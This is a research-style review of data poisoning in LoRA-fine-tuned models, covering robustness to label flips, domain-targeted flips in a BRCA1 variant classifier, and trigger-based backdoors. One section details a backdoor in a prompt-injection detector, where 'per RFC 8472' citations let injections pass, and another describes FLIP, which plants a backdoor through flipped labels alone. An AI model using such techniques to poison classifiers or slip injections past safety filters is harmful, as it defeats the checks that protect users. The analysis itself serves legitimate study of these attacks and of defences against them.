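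LoRA may also be worse at removing a backdoor than at resisting one. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) attributes the persistence of backdoors through LoRA fine-tuning mainly to updates that are too weak and point in unhelpful directions, rather than to low rank. In its theory, an update above a critical strength overrides the internal signals that the trigger produces. Regularising the update during training and rescaling it afterwards lowered attack success substantially, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed high. If this explanation is right, low rank is a poor guide to how an adapter will behave around backdoors in general.

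### The argument that LoRA resists label noise

Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, starts from the same restriction but reaches the opposite conclusion about random flips. Steele's argument has three parts, on capacity, the choice of rank and the order of learning.

The capacity result counts how many independent numbers a rank-$r$ update contains. This is $r^2$ fewer than the $r(d+k)$ values that LoRA trains, because different pairs of matrices can give the same product:

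$$r(d + k - r)$$

Steele shows that if there are more training examples than this, there is some assignment of labels that the adapter can't fit. The inference is that LoRA will then fit the pattern in the correct labels and fail to fit the rest.

For one 1,024 by 1,024 matrix at rank 8, the count is 8 × 2,040 = 16,320, well below the roughly 67,000 examples in the full SST-2 training set. But people rarely adapt a single matrix. Adapting two matrices in each of BERT-large's 24 layers brings the total to about 783,000, nearly 12 times the number of examples, so the bound doesn't rule out LoRA memorising the whole dataset. The margin was far greater in Yuan and colleagues' SST-2 experiment, where the adapter had 13.7 million trainable values for 5,099 examples.

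The count of independent parameters predicts the result better in one of Steele's own experiments. Steele trained adapters of different ranks on AG News for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, using DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Adapters of rank 2 and 4 couldn't fit all the flipped labels, while those of rank 32 and 64 nearly did, even when 40% of labels were flipped. DistilBERT has six layers of width 768, so adapting two matrices in each layer gives about 74,000 independent parameters at rank 4 and 578,000 at rank 32. The number of training examples in AG News, about 120,000, lies between these two counts.

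Even where the bound applies, it shows only that there is some labelling the adapter cannot fit, which is why Steele describes it as existential. That labelling need not be the one the attacker produced. An adapter may also fit more labels than the count suggests, because classification requires only that the labelled class score highest. The theorem also does not establish that an adapter short of capacity will fit the right labels and sacrifice the wrong ones. Steele needs the result about the order of learning to show that.

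The second theorem estimates the best rank. The expected error is a sum of three terms,

$$O(r^{-2\alpha}) + O\!\left(\frac{rd}{n}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{\eta\, rd}{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\eta$ is the share of flipped labels and $\alpha$ describes how easily a low-rank update can represent the task. A higher rank reduces the first term and increases the other two. The total is smallest when $r$ is proportional to

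$$\left(\frac{n}{d(1+\eta)}\right)^{1/(2\alpha+1)}$$

so more flips call for a lower rank. The predicted effect is tiny, however. With $\alpha = 1$, going from no flips to 40% flips multiplies the best rank by $(1/1.4)^{1/3} \approx 0.89$, which would turn a rank of 8 into about 7. Steele tried ranks from 2 to 64 on AG News at 30% flips and found that about 8 worked best. Since that was at a single flip rate, it doesn't test whether the best rank falls as flips increase. The formula also treats 40% flips as only slightly worse than none, because $1 + \eta$ rises from 1 to 1.4. In the two-class derivation, 40% flips shrink the gap between right and wrong labels to a fifth of its original size.

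The third theorem says that training learns the clean pattern first and starts memorising wrong labels around a time

$$t^* = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma\,\sigma_r}\log\frac{1}{\eta}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and $\sigma_r$ is the strength of the weakest clean signal that a rank-$r$ adapter can use. A higher learning rate brings memorisation forward, and so do more flips: $\log(1/\eta)$ is 43% smaller at 40% flips than at 20%. Steele's measurements on AG News show this order, as do Yuan and colleagues' on TREC.

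Steele adds that a lower rank delays memorisation and reports seeing this in the experiments. The formula doesn't obviously imply this, because the signals are ranked from strongest to weakest. A lower rank leaves out the weak ones and makes $\sigma_r$ larger, which would make $t^*$ earlier. The proof also assumes that training stays close to its starting point. This is similar to the kernel theory, which Liang and colleagues found doesn't quite describe real LoRA training.

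With 30% of labels flipped, DistilBERT with LoRA reached 91.5% accuracy on AG News and 88.0% on IMDB film reviews, in one run each. With Steele's own method for detecting wrong labels, accuracy on AG News was 91.5% at 20% flips and 90.9% at 40%. These scores are good, but Steele gives no clean-label score for comparison, so we can't calculate how much the flipped labels lowered accuracy. Steele also gives no results for a fully fine-tuned model, but cites earlier observations that LoRA is more robust than full fine-tuning and leaves a full comparison to future work.

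### A direct comparison

Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, compared full fine-tuning of BERT-base with rank-4 LoRA. They trained for 20 epochs with each method and tuned the learning rate separately. With clean labels, the two methods were nearly equal in accuracy. On SST-5, a set of film reviews graded on a five-point scale, full fine-tuning reached 53.4% and LoRA 53.6%. On BANKING77, a set of bank customers' queries sorted into 77 categories, they reached 92.9% and 93.0%.

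They report both accuracy at the best epoch and average accuracy over the last few epochs, and the difference between the two matters a great deal.

| Task and share of all labels flipped | Full, best epoch | LoRA, best epoch | Full, last epochs | LoRA, last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, 20% random | 51.3% | 52.0% | 47.0% | 49.5% |
| SST-5, 60% random | 47.9% | 48.2% | 35.5% | 46.1% |
| BANKING77, 20% random | 88.8% | 89.2% | 83.4% | 88.3% |
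| BANKING77, 60% random | 78.2% | 81.9% | 58.5% | 77.5% |
| BANKING77, 40% pairwise | 66.9% | 64.5% | 54.6% | 61.8% |
| TREC, 60% random | 90.2% | 89.4% | 55.9% | 77.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups, 60% random | 62.3% | 61.2% | 37.6% | 51.5% |

Neither method is consistently more accurate at the best epoch. By the last epochs, LoRA is more accurate in every row, by 2.5 to 21 points. Results on SST-5 were similar with BERT-large, the model Liang and colleagues used. With 60% of labels flipped, LoRA led by 1.2 points at the best epoch and 9.1 at the end.

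On BANKING77, the flip rate alone is also a poor guide to the damage. Pairwise flips at 40% did more damage than random flips at 60%, for both methods. Random flips spread the wrong labels over 76 other classes, so no single wrong label appears nearly as often as the right one. At low rates, either kind of flip does little harm. With 10% pairwise flips, LoRA's accuracy at its best epoch was 90.1%, a loss of 2.9 points.

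Kim and colleagues attribute LoRA's advantage to its difficulty in memorising wrong labels. They measured the loss separately on correctly labelled and mislabelled training examples, and LoRA fitted the mislabelled ones less well than full fine-tuning did. But flipped labels also made LoRA worse at fitting the correct examples, which is close to what Liang and colleagues propose. Kim and colleagues' remedy, CleaR, uses each example's loss to estimate whether its label is right and lets doubtful examples bypass the adapter in some layers. On BANKING77 with 60% of labels flipped, CleaR raised LoRA's accuracy over the last epochs from 77.5% to 83.5%.

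LoRA probably memorised less here because it was slower to learn the wrong labels, not because of the capacity bound. Even at rank 4, the adapter had more than 100,000 trainable values, and SST-5 has only 8,544 training examples, so LoRA could probably have memorised the wrong labels eventually.

Stopping full fine-tuning early can give much of the same protection. The held-out labels used to decide when to stop don't need to be clean, at least when the flips are random and there are two classes. If a model's true accuracy is $a$ and a fraction $e$ of the held-out labels are flipped, its expected accuracy on those labels is $(1-2e)a + e$, so the epoch that scores best on flipped labels should also be the best on true ones. But the flips shrink the differences between epochs. At 40% flips, a true difference of 10 points appears as 2, which takes a large held-out set to detect.

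### Could training length and learning rate explain the disagreement?

Liang and colleagues trained on at most 80,000 examples (10,000 steps of eight), which is about 1.2 epochs on SST-2, whereas Kim and colleagues trained for 20 epochs. A model trained on each example about once has little opportunity to memorise it, so LoRA's resistance to memorisation would hardly help.

How fast each method learns the real task would matter more. When a two-class model starts out undecided, the average push towards the right answer is proportional to $q - \tfrac12$, and flipping a fraction $e$ of the labels multiplies this push by $1 - 2e$. At 40% flips, the push is one fifth as strong. A method that barely finishes learning from clean labels in the available time would then fall well short. LoRA could easily be such a method because its first steps are restricted. If so, LoRA loses more accuracy in short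 runs and less in long ones, and both sets of results are correct. This explanation is an inference that neither paper tested.

Liang and colleagues used learning rates of 0.00003 for low-rank LoRA and 0.000003 for full fine-tuning. This tenfold gap is normal, and the ranges that Kim and colleagues searched differ by the same factor. But every rate Kim and colleagues tried was more than three times the corresponding rate in Liang and colleagues' experiments, which again suggests that Liang and colleagues stopped at a much earlier stage of learning.

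Their rank comparison is harder to interpret because high-rank LoRA trained at the lower rate of 0.000003. Its better accuracy under random flips could be due to the rank, the learning rate or both. The result also fits poorly with the short-training explanation, because a model that hadn't finished learning should do worse at a lower rate. Perhaps the higher rank made up for the lower rate, or perhaps the low-rank adapters learned too fast and fitted some of the wrong labels after all. Finding out would require training every rank at every learning rate. The short-training explanation should also be weaker on the smaller GLUE tasks, because 80,000 examples would cover a dataset of 8,500 more than nine times.

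Comparisons with other parameter-efficient tuning methods suggest that training fewer weights slows memorisation. In Kim and colleagues' tests on TREC with 60% flips, accuracy over the last epochs was 55.9% for full fine-tuning. It was 70.6% for a method that trained 0.455% as many weights, 77.2% for LoRA (0.111%) and 91.9% for BitFit (0.078%), which trains only the model's bias terms. This order doesn't always hold, as LoRA did better than BitFit on SST-5. The methods also differ in more than the number of weights they train, so these results don't show the effect of changing only LoRA's rank.

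LoRA's advantage also depends on the flips being random. Kim and colleagues ran a version of the SST-5 test in which the flips fell mostly on ambiguous reviews and changed each label to the second most likely class, as a human annotator's mistakes might. With 60% of labels flipped this way, LoRA's accuracy over the last epochs was 39.8%, against 38.9% for full fine-tuning. With random flips at the same rate, LoRA led full fine-tuning by 10.6 points. A model doesn't have to memorise wrong labels one at a time if they follow a pattern, so a model that is slow to memorise may learn them almost as easily as the right ones.

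## What happens when only one domain's labels are flipped?

Flipping labels in only one domain teaches the model a reversed rule for that domain, which may also affect its predictions in others. The BRCA1 experiment by Koilakos and colleagues measured the effects both inside and outside the flipped domain. Their classifier was a logistic regression (a simple linear model) trained on the outputs of a frozen Evo 2 7B, not a LoRA adapter. One of their figures does show the result beside a LoRA experiment, which poisoned raw DNA sequences.

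### The BRCA1 experiment

Cells use BRCA1 to repair broken DNA, and this repair requires both the RING and BRCT regions of the protein to be intact. *Functional and mutational landscapes of BRCA1 for homology-directed repair and therapy resistance* lists changes in the RING region that stop BRCA1 from binding the protein BARD1, and changes in the BRCT region that stop it from binding three other proteins.

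The labels come from a 2018 experiment by Findlay and colleagues, who edited the gene in human cells one DNA letter at a time and measured how well the cells survived. Koilakos and colleagues labelled each variant functional or loss-of-function. Their 3,644 variants were split between BRCT (1,736), RING (795) and "other exons" (1,113). Exons are the segments of a gene that remain in its final message.

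The 1,113 variants in the third group are puzzling because RING and BRCT seem to account for all the exons in the data. *Quantifying prediction of pathogenicity for within-codon concordance (PM5)* describes Findlay and colleagues' data as 3,893 variants in 13 exons covering RING and BRCT. Koilakos and colleagues assign exons 2 to 5 to RING and exons 15 to 23 to BRCT, which already makes 13. If some of the 1,113 variants belong to BRCT, then flipping "all" the BRCT labels left correct labels on close relatives of the flipped variants, and the attack was weaker than it sounds.

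Koilakos and colleagues turned each variant into numbers by running Evo 2 on the 8,192 letters of DNA around it, once with the change and once without. They averaged the model's internal activations over each sequence and subtracted one average from the other. The logistic regression then learned one weight for each number in the difference.

Evo 2 7B's internal vectors have 4,096 numbers, and five-fold cross-validation left about 2,915 variants for training in each fold. With more weights than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling, including one that is correct in RING and flipped in BRCT, although a penalty on large weights makes this less likely. Using a linear classifier therefore doesn't by itself force the two domains to share a rule.

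### The effect of the flips

The AUROC for BRCT variants fell slowly at first and then steeply. Each figure below is an average over the ten seeds.

| BRCT labels flipped | Share of all labels | BRCT AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.849 |
| 10% | 4.8% | 0.826 |
| 20% | 9.5% | 0.817 |
| 40% | 19.1% | 0.793 |
| 60% | 28.6% | 0.732 |
| 80% | 38.1% | 0.576 |
| 100% | 47.6% | 0.415 |

A straight line between the last two rows crosses 0.5, the level of chance, at about 89% flipped. This is well above 50%, the point at which BRCT's own labels stop carrying any information. With 60% of BRCT's labels wrong, the classifier still ranked BRCT variants well. It can only have learned this from the correct labels outside BRCT, so leakage from clean domains also improves predictions in the poisoned one.

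Even the last row shows only a weak reversal, since exactly reversing the clean classifier's ranking would give an AUROC of 0.151. In Koilakos and colleagues' plot of individual predictions, the BRCT variants cluster around a 30–40% probability of lost function, which is closer to uncertainty than to the "confidently wrong guidance" they warn a physician could receive. Such predictions would still do harm, because a clinic that flagged only high probabilities would miss the dangerous BRCT variants.

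When every BRCT label was flipped, RING's AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.791. This leakage of −0.058 was about 13% of the −0.434 change in BRCT's own AUROC. The AUROC for the whole dataset fell from 0.886 to 0.661, which someone who never checked the domains separately might attribute to noisy data.

In the reverse test, with all the RING labels flipped, RING fell to 0.649 and BRCT to 0.789. The domain with flipped labels was therefore damaged most in both tests. But the attack on RING was less selective than the one on BRCT, with leakage of −0.060, or 30% of the damage inside RING, from fewer than half as many flipped labels.

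Koilakos and colleagues attribute RING's milder decline to its smaller number of variants, which gave the classifier less evidence for a reversed rule. But the number of flips can't be the whole explanation. Flipping 795 labels in BRCT would reverse about 46% of that domain and, judging by the table, give an AUROC of roughly 0.775, while the same number of flips lowered RING's AUROC to 0.649. The number of correct labels that remain, both inside and outside the domain, also matters.

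### Why the damage spreads

Koilakos and colleagues explain the leakage by saying that the two domains partly overlap in Evo 2's internal representation and that the classifier has a single decision boundary. As in the kernel calculation for a single layer, a training step on one example affects another according to how similar they are. Logistic regression gives an input $x$ the score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and converts it to a probability $\sigma(s(x))$. Leaving aside the penalty on large weights, one step of size $\gamma$ on an example $x$ with label $y$ changes the score of any other input $x'$ by

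$$\Delta s(x') = \gamma\,\big(y - \sigma(s(x))\big)\,(x \cdot x' + 1)$$

The 1 comes from $b$ and shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect AUROC. Only the similarity term $x \cdot x'$ can change the ranking. The formula has no term for domain, so if a RING variant resembles a BRCT variant by this measure, flipping the BRCT variant's label also pushes the RING variant's score the wrong way.

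The formula also shows that a flipped label can produce a larger step than a correct one. Suppose the classifier gives a harmful variant a 90% probability of lost function. A correct label ($y = 1$) makes the bracket 0.1, while a flipped one ($y = 0$) makes it −0.9, so the flipped label's step is nine times as large and in the opposite direction.

### A toy model of the spillover

A simple calculation, which is not from Koilakos and colleagues' paper, illustrates how similar the domains would have to be to produce these results.

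Suppose that in BRCT, loss-of-function variants differ from functional ones along a direction $u_A$, and that in the rest of the data they differ along $u_B$. Both directions have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$. If $c = 1$, one rule works everywhere, and if $c = 0$, the two rules have nothing in common. Each correctly labelled example adds its domain's direction to the classifier's weights, and each flipped one subtracts it. When the attacker flips a fraction $p$ of the BRCT labels,

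$$w = n_A(1-2p)\,u_A + n_B\,u_B$$

with $n_A = 1{,}736$ and $n_B = 1{,}908$. Within BRCT, the gap between the average scores of the two classes is proportional to

$$w \cdot u_A = n_A(1-2p) + n_B\,c$$

The first term comes from BRCT's own labels and the second from everyone else's. The ranking reverses when their sum drops below zero, at

$$p^* = \frac12 + \frac{c\,n_B}{2\,n_A}$$

Setting $p^*$ to the observed 89% gives $c \approx 0.72$.

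The reverse test flips every label in RING, which has 795 variants, with 2,849 outside it. Using the same $c$, the gap within RING is $-795 + 0.72 \times 2{,}849 \approx 1{,}256$, which is still positive, so RING should stay above chance, as it did. This is a weak test, because any $c$ above 0.28 gives the same prediction. At $c = 0.72$, an attacker can reverse a domain only if it makes up more than $c/(1+c)$, or about 42%, of the dataset. BRCT is above this threshold at 48%, and RING is below it at 22%.

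The toy model also predicts each AUROC if the variants are normally distributed around their class averages, with equal spread in every direction. The AUROC is then $\Phi(k\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the domain's own direction, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $k$ is set to make the clean AUROC 0.849. This formula matches the whole BRCT curve to within about 0.03, predicting 0.844 at 10% flipped, 0.813 at 40% and 0.606 at 80%. It is less accurate when RING is involved.

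| Labels flipped | Scored on | Measured AUROC | Toy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All BRCT | BRCT | 0.415 | 0.383 |
| All BRCT | RING | 0.791 | 0.702 |
| All RING | RING | 0.649 | 0.749 |
| All RING | BRCT | 0.789 | 0.845 |

These errors probably come from the model's assumptions. It counts every example equally, whereas logistic regression gives more influence to examples it fits badly. When only RING's labels are wrong, they are a minority that conflicts with the rest, so they may do disproportionate damage. The model also uses one value of $c$ for every pair of domains. RING's resilience in the second row suggests that it resembles BRCT less than the 1,113 other variants do, which would make sense if some of those belong to BRCT. But lower similarity should also have protected BRCT in the last row, where BRCT did worse than predicted. Finally, the model assumes the two classes are equally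 common, but 77% of the variants are functional.

A value of 0.72 is at least plausible. The PM5 study had to remove nonsense variants, which cut the protein short, from the same source data. Such variants can disable the protein in either region, so a classifier can apply what it learns about them in RING to BRCT. Anyone with the embeddings could measure $c$ directly by comparing the difference between class averages in one domain with the same difference in the other.

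### Would a fine-tuned model behave the same way?

Results from one simple classifier don't always hold for another. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that random flips at a 20% rate lowered logistic regression's accuracy on handwritten digits by 7 percentage points, while a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) never lost more than 0.75 points. Fine-tuning a network differs more fundamentally from training either classifier, because it can change the representation as well as the boundary.

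The explanation extends to whole networks through the neural tangent kernel, which compares gradients instead of inputs. An output's gradient lists how much the output would change if each trainable weight were nudged. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) show that when training changes a network only slightly, a step on $x$ changes the output at $x'$ in proportion to the inner product of the gradients at $x$ and $x'$. In logistic regression, the gradient with respect to $w$ is $x$, so the inner product is again $x \cdot x'$.

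Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, separate this product into two parts. For a network that computes an embedding $\phi(x)$ and then a single score $v \cdot \phi(x) + b$, it is

$$\big(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x') + 1\big) + v^{\top}J(x)\,J(x')^{\top}v$$

where $J(x)$ describes how the embedding changes with the trainable weights. When the network is frozen, $J$ is zero and only the first part remains, which is the case Koilakos and colleagues tested. A LoRA adapter adds the second part. Its size grows with the square of $v$, so the balance between the two depends on how large the final layer's weights are when fine-tuning begins.

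The second part could make the domains more or less entangled. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of sentences on Llama-2-7B and found that the similarity of their embeddings poorly predicted the similarity of their LoRA gradients. The cosine of 0.72 may therefore be a poor guide to what an adapter would do.

Low rank adds a further uncertainty, because LoRA's first step compares inputs through the random matrix $A$. After correcting for the overall shrinkage, the apparent similarity between two unrelated inputs is zero on average but typically off by about $1/\sqrt{r}$, or 0.35 at rank 8 and 0.13 at rank 64. Some unrelated domains would therefore appear similar in a given layer by chance. A large model has many layers, so these errors should mostly average out.

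Experiments on text classifiers suggest that the damage from wrong labels can stay much more confined to one domain than it did in the BRCA1 classifier. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) used BERT to classify film reviews and attacked small clusters of similar reviews, each about 1% of the training set. They added mislabelled reviews instead of altering existing ones. With two mislabelled reviews for every correct one in the cluster, accuracy on the five worst-hit clusters fell by an average of 30.3 points under full fine-tuning and 6.1 points when they trained only BERT's last block and the final classifier. Accuracy outside the cluster fell by at most one point in both cases.

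With a cosine of 0.72, the toy model would predict almost no damage to a domain that small, because the clean 99% would outweigh it. Full fine-tuning behaved as though the similarity were far lower. The comparison also suggests that training fewer weights limits the damage, but it doesn't show how LoRA would compare, because LoRA trains even fewer weights and usually spreads them over every layer.

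Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, found a similar effect of model size. They trained BERT models of different sizes to detect toxic comments and flipped two thirds of the labels in one subgroup at a time. Accuracy on a subgroup of 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists fell by 2 points in the smallest model and 82 points in a larger one. Model size hardly mattered for large subgroups. In a test on artificial data, the decision boundary of their logistic regression barely moved because neighbouring examples were correctly labelled.

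They also prove that if a classifier's predictions for each subgroup depend only on that subgroup's own labels, flipping more than half of those labels reverses the predictions. This is the toy model with $c = 0$, where $p^*$ is 50% for a domain of any size. If a LoRA-tuned model is closer to this extreme than logistic regression, the BRCA1 result understates how easily flips can reverse a domain's predictions and overstates how far the damage spreads to other domains.

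But these text attacks were easier than the one on BRCT. Jagielski and colleagues gave all the added reviews in a cluster the same label, and the subgroup in Gupta and colleagues' example contained only non-toxic comments. The model only had to learn that one kind of text belongs to one class. In the BRCT attack, the model had to keep distinguishing harmful variants from harmless ones and give the opposite answer.

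### How realistic is the attack?

Pushing performance on BRCT below chance took about 1,550 wrong labels, or 43% of the dataset. An ordinary contributor to a public database could not do that. The labels come from a single published experiment, so an attacker would have to replace the file or persuade people to download an altered copy, and comparing the altered file with the original would expose the change.

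Flipping all the BRCT labels would also make the file's class balance look odd. If BRCT has the same mix of classes as the whole dataset, the share of loss-of-function variants in the file would rise from 23% to about 49%. Other laboratories' measurements would contradict the flipped labels. *Functional pre-therapeutic evaluation by genome editing of variants of uncertain significance* reports results for five variants that Findlay and colleagues had also tested, and the two sets of results agreed on all five.

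An attacker who could alter only 10% of the BRCT labels would flip 174 of them and lower the AUROC by 0.023. This means the chance of ranking a random harmful BRCT variant below a random harmless one would rise from 15.1% to 17.4%. The change would be hard to notice, but it is small for an attack that flips one in 21 of all the labels. The experiment shows that an attack can concentrate damage in one domain, but it does not show that a small attack can do much damage.

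### The missing LoRA experiment

No published study appears to have flipped one domain's labels, trained a LoRA adapter on the data, and measured how much the errors spread to a domain whose labels stayed correct. Liang and colleagues trained LoRA on flipped labels, but flipped them at random across the whole dataset.

*Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (Krishna, Naik and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test. They trained rank-64 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B on Amazon product reviews, once with correct star ratings and once with deliberately wrong ones, and tested both on other tasks. Accuracy was slightly higher after training on the wrong ratings, at 16.75% versus 15.85% on reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart, 48.80% versus 48.65% on IMDB film reviews, and 4.02% versus 3.34% on school mathematics problems.

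These scores are weak evidence that the wrong labels did no harm outside their domain, because both adapters did so badly there that they could hardly have done worse. IMDB has two equally common classes, so 48.65% is no better than guessing, and the model without any adapter scored 63.55% on Flipkart and 9.78% on the mathematics problems. Elsewhere in the same paper, an adapter trained on correctly labelled Amazon reviews scored 39.95%, 69.05% and 12.97% on the three tasks. Krishna and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also don't report how many labels they changed or how accurate the adapters were on Amazon reviews, so it isn't clear that the wrong labels had any effect even there.

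A proper test could reuse the BRCA1 data. It would train adapters for Evo 2, each with a final classification layer, on clean labels, on flipped BRCT labels and on flipped RING labels. One more run would flip only 795 BRCT labels to match the size of the RING attack, and another would spread the same number of flips over the whole dataset. Full fine-tuning and the frozen model would serve as comparisons. The test should vary rank and training time, since both may greatly affect how LoRA responds to random flips. Each seed should also start the adapter from different random values, which was unnecessary for the existing ten seeds.

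The test variants should come from DNA positions absent from the training data. Up to three variants share each position, so under the existing random split, the training set often included other variants at the same position as a test variant, with flipped labels. This may have made the attack look stronger within BRCT than it would be on new positions.

Such an experiment could also test whether gradient similarity explains the leakage. Before training, researchers could measure how closely the adapter's gradients for BRCT variants match those for RING variants. If the explanation is right, RING should lose the most accuracy in the runs where the gradients match most closely.

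## How do a trigger and flipped labels together create a backdoor?

Random label flips do limited harm because nothing in the inputs predicts which labels are wrong. An attacker can make the wrong labels predictable by putting the same phrase, the trigger, into every mislabelled example. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) describes the usual method, in which the attacker adds the trigger to some training inputs and changes their labels to the target class, so the model learns to treat the trigger as strong evidence for that class.

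### A classifier with two features

Suppose a classifier uses only two features of a customer review. The wording, $c$, is +1 if the words are mostly favourable and −1 if they are mostly unfavourable. The other feature, $t$, is 1 if the review contains a certain phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier assigns the label "positive" a probability of $\sigma(w_c c + w_t t)$. In 1,000 clean reviews, half of them worded favourably, the wording matches the label 90% of the time, so training brings $w_c$ to about 2.2, where $\sigma(2.2) = 0.90$.

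The attacker now adds 25 unfavourable reviews that contain the phrase and carry the label "positive". No other review contains it. If $p$ is the probability of "positive" that the classifier gives these 25 reviews, one training step of size $\gamma$ changes the trigger's weight by

$$\Delta w_t = \gamma \sum (y - p)\,t = 25\,\gamma\,(1 - p)$$

The 1,000 clean reviews add nothing to the sum because $t = 0$ for all of them. With $\gamma = 0.04$, the weight grows by $1 - p$ at each step. The table uses a fixed $w_c = 2.2$ to keep the arithmetic simple.

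| Training steps | Weight on the trigger | "Positive", unfavourable review with trigger | "Positive", unfavourable review without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 21% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.69 | 37% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.31 | 53% | 10% |
| 5 | 3.14 | 72% | 10% |
| 10 | 4.14 | 87% | 10% |

After the third step, the trigger outweighs the wording. Its weight keeps growing, but more slowly, because every review with the phrase is labeled "positive", while the wording matches the label only 90% of the time. The last column doesn't change, since $w_t$ has no effect on a review without the phrase.

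In a full calculation, the poisoned reviews would also lower $w_c$ for a while, because they pair unfavourable words with a positive label. This effect fades as the trigger's weight comes to account for their labels. If the attacker had added the same 25 reviews without the phrase, $w_c$ would have settled at 1.97 instead of 2.2. The trigger therefore creates the backdoor and also helps preserve the classifier's ordinary performance.

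The table also suggests why attack success can rise abruptly. The probability of "positive" rises gradually from 37% to 53%, but the classifier's answer switches from "negative" to "positive" on every such review at once when that probability passes 50%.

### A backdoor in a LoRA adapter

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measured this process in adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open-weight chat model. The adapters classified user prompts as "injection" or "benign". A prompt injection is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions, and a developer might use such a classifier to screen users' messages. A backdoor in the classifier would let anyone who knew the trigger get injections past it.

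The clean training set had 546 prompts. Lelle copied some of the injections at random, put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each copy and labelled the copies "benign". (RFCs are numbered documents, many of which define internet standards.) The original injections stayed in the data with their correct labels, so the model was trained on each copied prompt under both labels, and only the citation distinguished the two versions.

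Each adapter had rank 16 and trained for 200 steps of 16 examples, or between five and six passes through the data. In a first series, with one seed per setting, the adapter trained with 10 poisoned examples let through 1 of 60 triggered injections, the same as a clean adapter. The adapter trained with 25 poisoned examples let through all 60. Both it and the clean adapter scored 95.7% accuracy on the 116 ordinary test prompts, so a buyer who ran only the standard test would have missed the backdoor.

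Those 25 examples make up 4.4% of the 571 training examples, which include them. Lelle's figure is 4.2%, which matches 23 examples divided by the 546 clean ones.

A second series used three seeds at each count from 15 to 24:

| Poisoned examples | Mean attack success | Standard deviation across seeds | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points | 94.5% |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 points | 95.7% |
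| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 points | 96.3% |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points | 96.8% |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points | 95.7% |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 points | 95.7% |

The 100% at 25 examples comes from a single seed, so the 94% at 24 is a safer estimate of how reliable the attack is. With about 20 to 22 examples, success depended heavily on the seed. Lelle attributes this to which injections the attacker copied, and some may well work better as poison than others. But each seed also changed the adapter's starting values and the order of the data, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

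The attack's success also depended on the adapter's rank. With 25 poisoned examples, rank-8 adapters averaged only 52.8% attack success and lost almost no clean accuracy. This agrees with Liang and colleagues' result that a higher rank makes LoRA less robust against backdoors.

### Which part of the trigger the model learns

Every poisoned example contains the words "per", "RFC" and "section", so any of them, or the whole form of the citation, would predict the flipped label equally well. Lelle expected the adapter to learn the form, a technical authority followed by a section number. To test this, Lelle put 42 prefixes in front of the test injections. The figures below come from one adapter at each poison count.

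| Text in front of the injection | 20 poisoned examples | 50 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 53% | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 26% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 20% | 90% |
| ISO, NIST and similar citations with a section number | 4% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 0% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 1% | 3% |

With 50 poisoned examples, the backdoor depended almost entirely on "RFC". Any RFC citation set it off, while citations of the same form to ISO or NIST mostly failed. Those citations still had some effect, since a clean adapter let through none of the injections with them, and one reference to an ISO standard got 35–38% of injections through in a related test. With 20 examples, the adapter came closer to memorising the exact phrase, and other RFC citations worked only half as well.

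Lelle used the same training data to train three adapters for a different model, Llama 3.2 1B, with 25 poisoned examples each. One reached only about 30% attack success. The other two learned a different trigger, the opening letters "per". Prefixes starting with "per" succeeded 84–90% of the time on average, while other prefixes succeeded 6–10% of the time. Even a nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory" worked, apparently because the model's tokenizer splits off "per" as its first token.

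An attacker therefore doesn't fully control the trigger, and a tester can't infer it from the poisoned data. A backdoor can also respond to meaning rather than a specific token. The backdoor that Hughes and colleagues trained on references to Joe Biden also responded to other politicians' names, which have little in common with his except their meaning.

### Backdoors from labels alone

In the two-feature classifier, a trigger that never appears in training can't gain weight, because $t$ is zero in every term of the sum. But FLIP, a method by Jha and colleagues, plants a backdoor in an image classifier without putting the trigger in any training image.

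It starts by training another network on conventionally poisoned images, with trigger and wrong label together, and saving its weights along the way. From saved weights $\theta_k$, one step on the poisoned images leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. A step from the same weights on the clean versions of those images, with labels that the attacker can adjust, leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. FLIP adjusts the labels to reduce

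$$\frac{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k \rVert^2}$$

If this gap were zero at every step, training on clean images with the adjusted labels would reproduce the backdoored network exactly. The adjusted labels are probabilities spread over the classes, but an annotator has to choose one class per image. FLIP therefore flips only the labels where the probability of a wrong class exceeds that of the right class by the most.

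CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. A network trained with 1,000 training labels flipped (2% of the total) classified 99.4% of trucks as deer when a faint wave pattern covered the photograph. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. Relabelling randomly chosen trucks as deer took roughly ten times as many flips. Choosing the images whose pixels most resembled the pattern worked no better than choosing at random, so the similarity that makes the attack work must be in the network's internal features.

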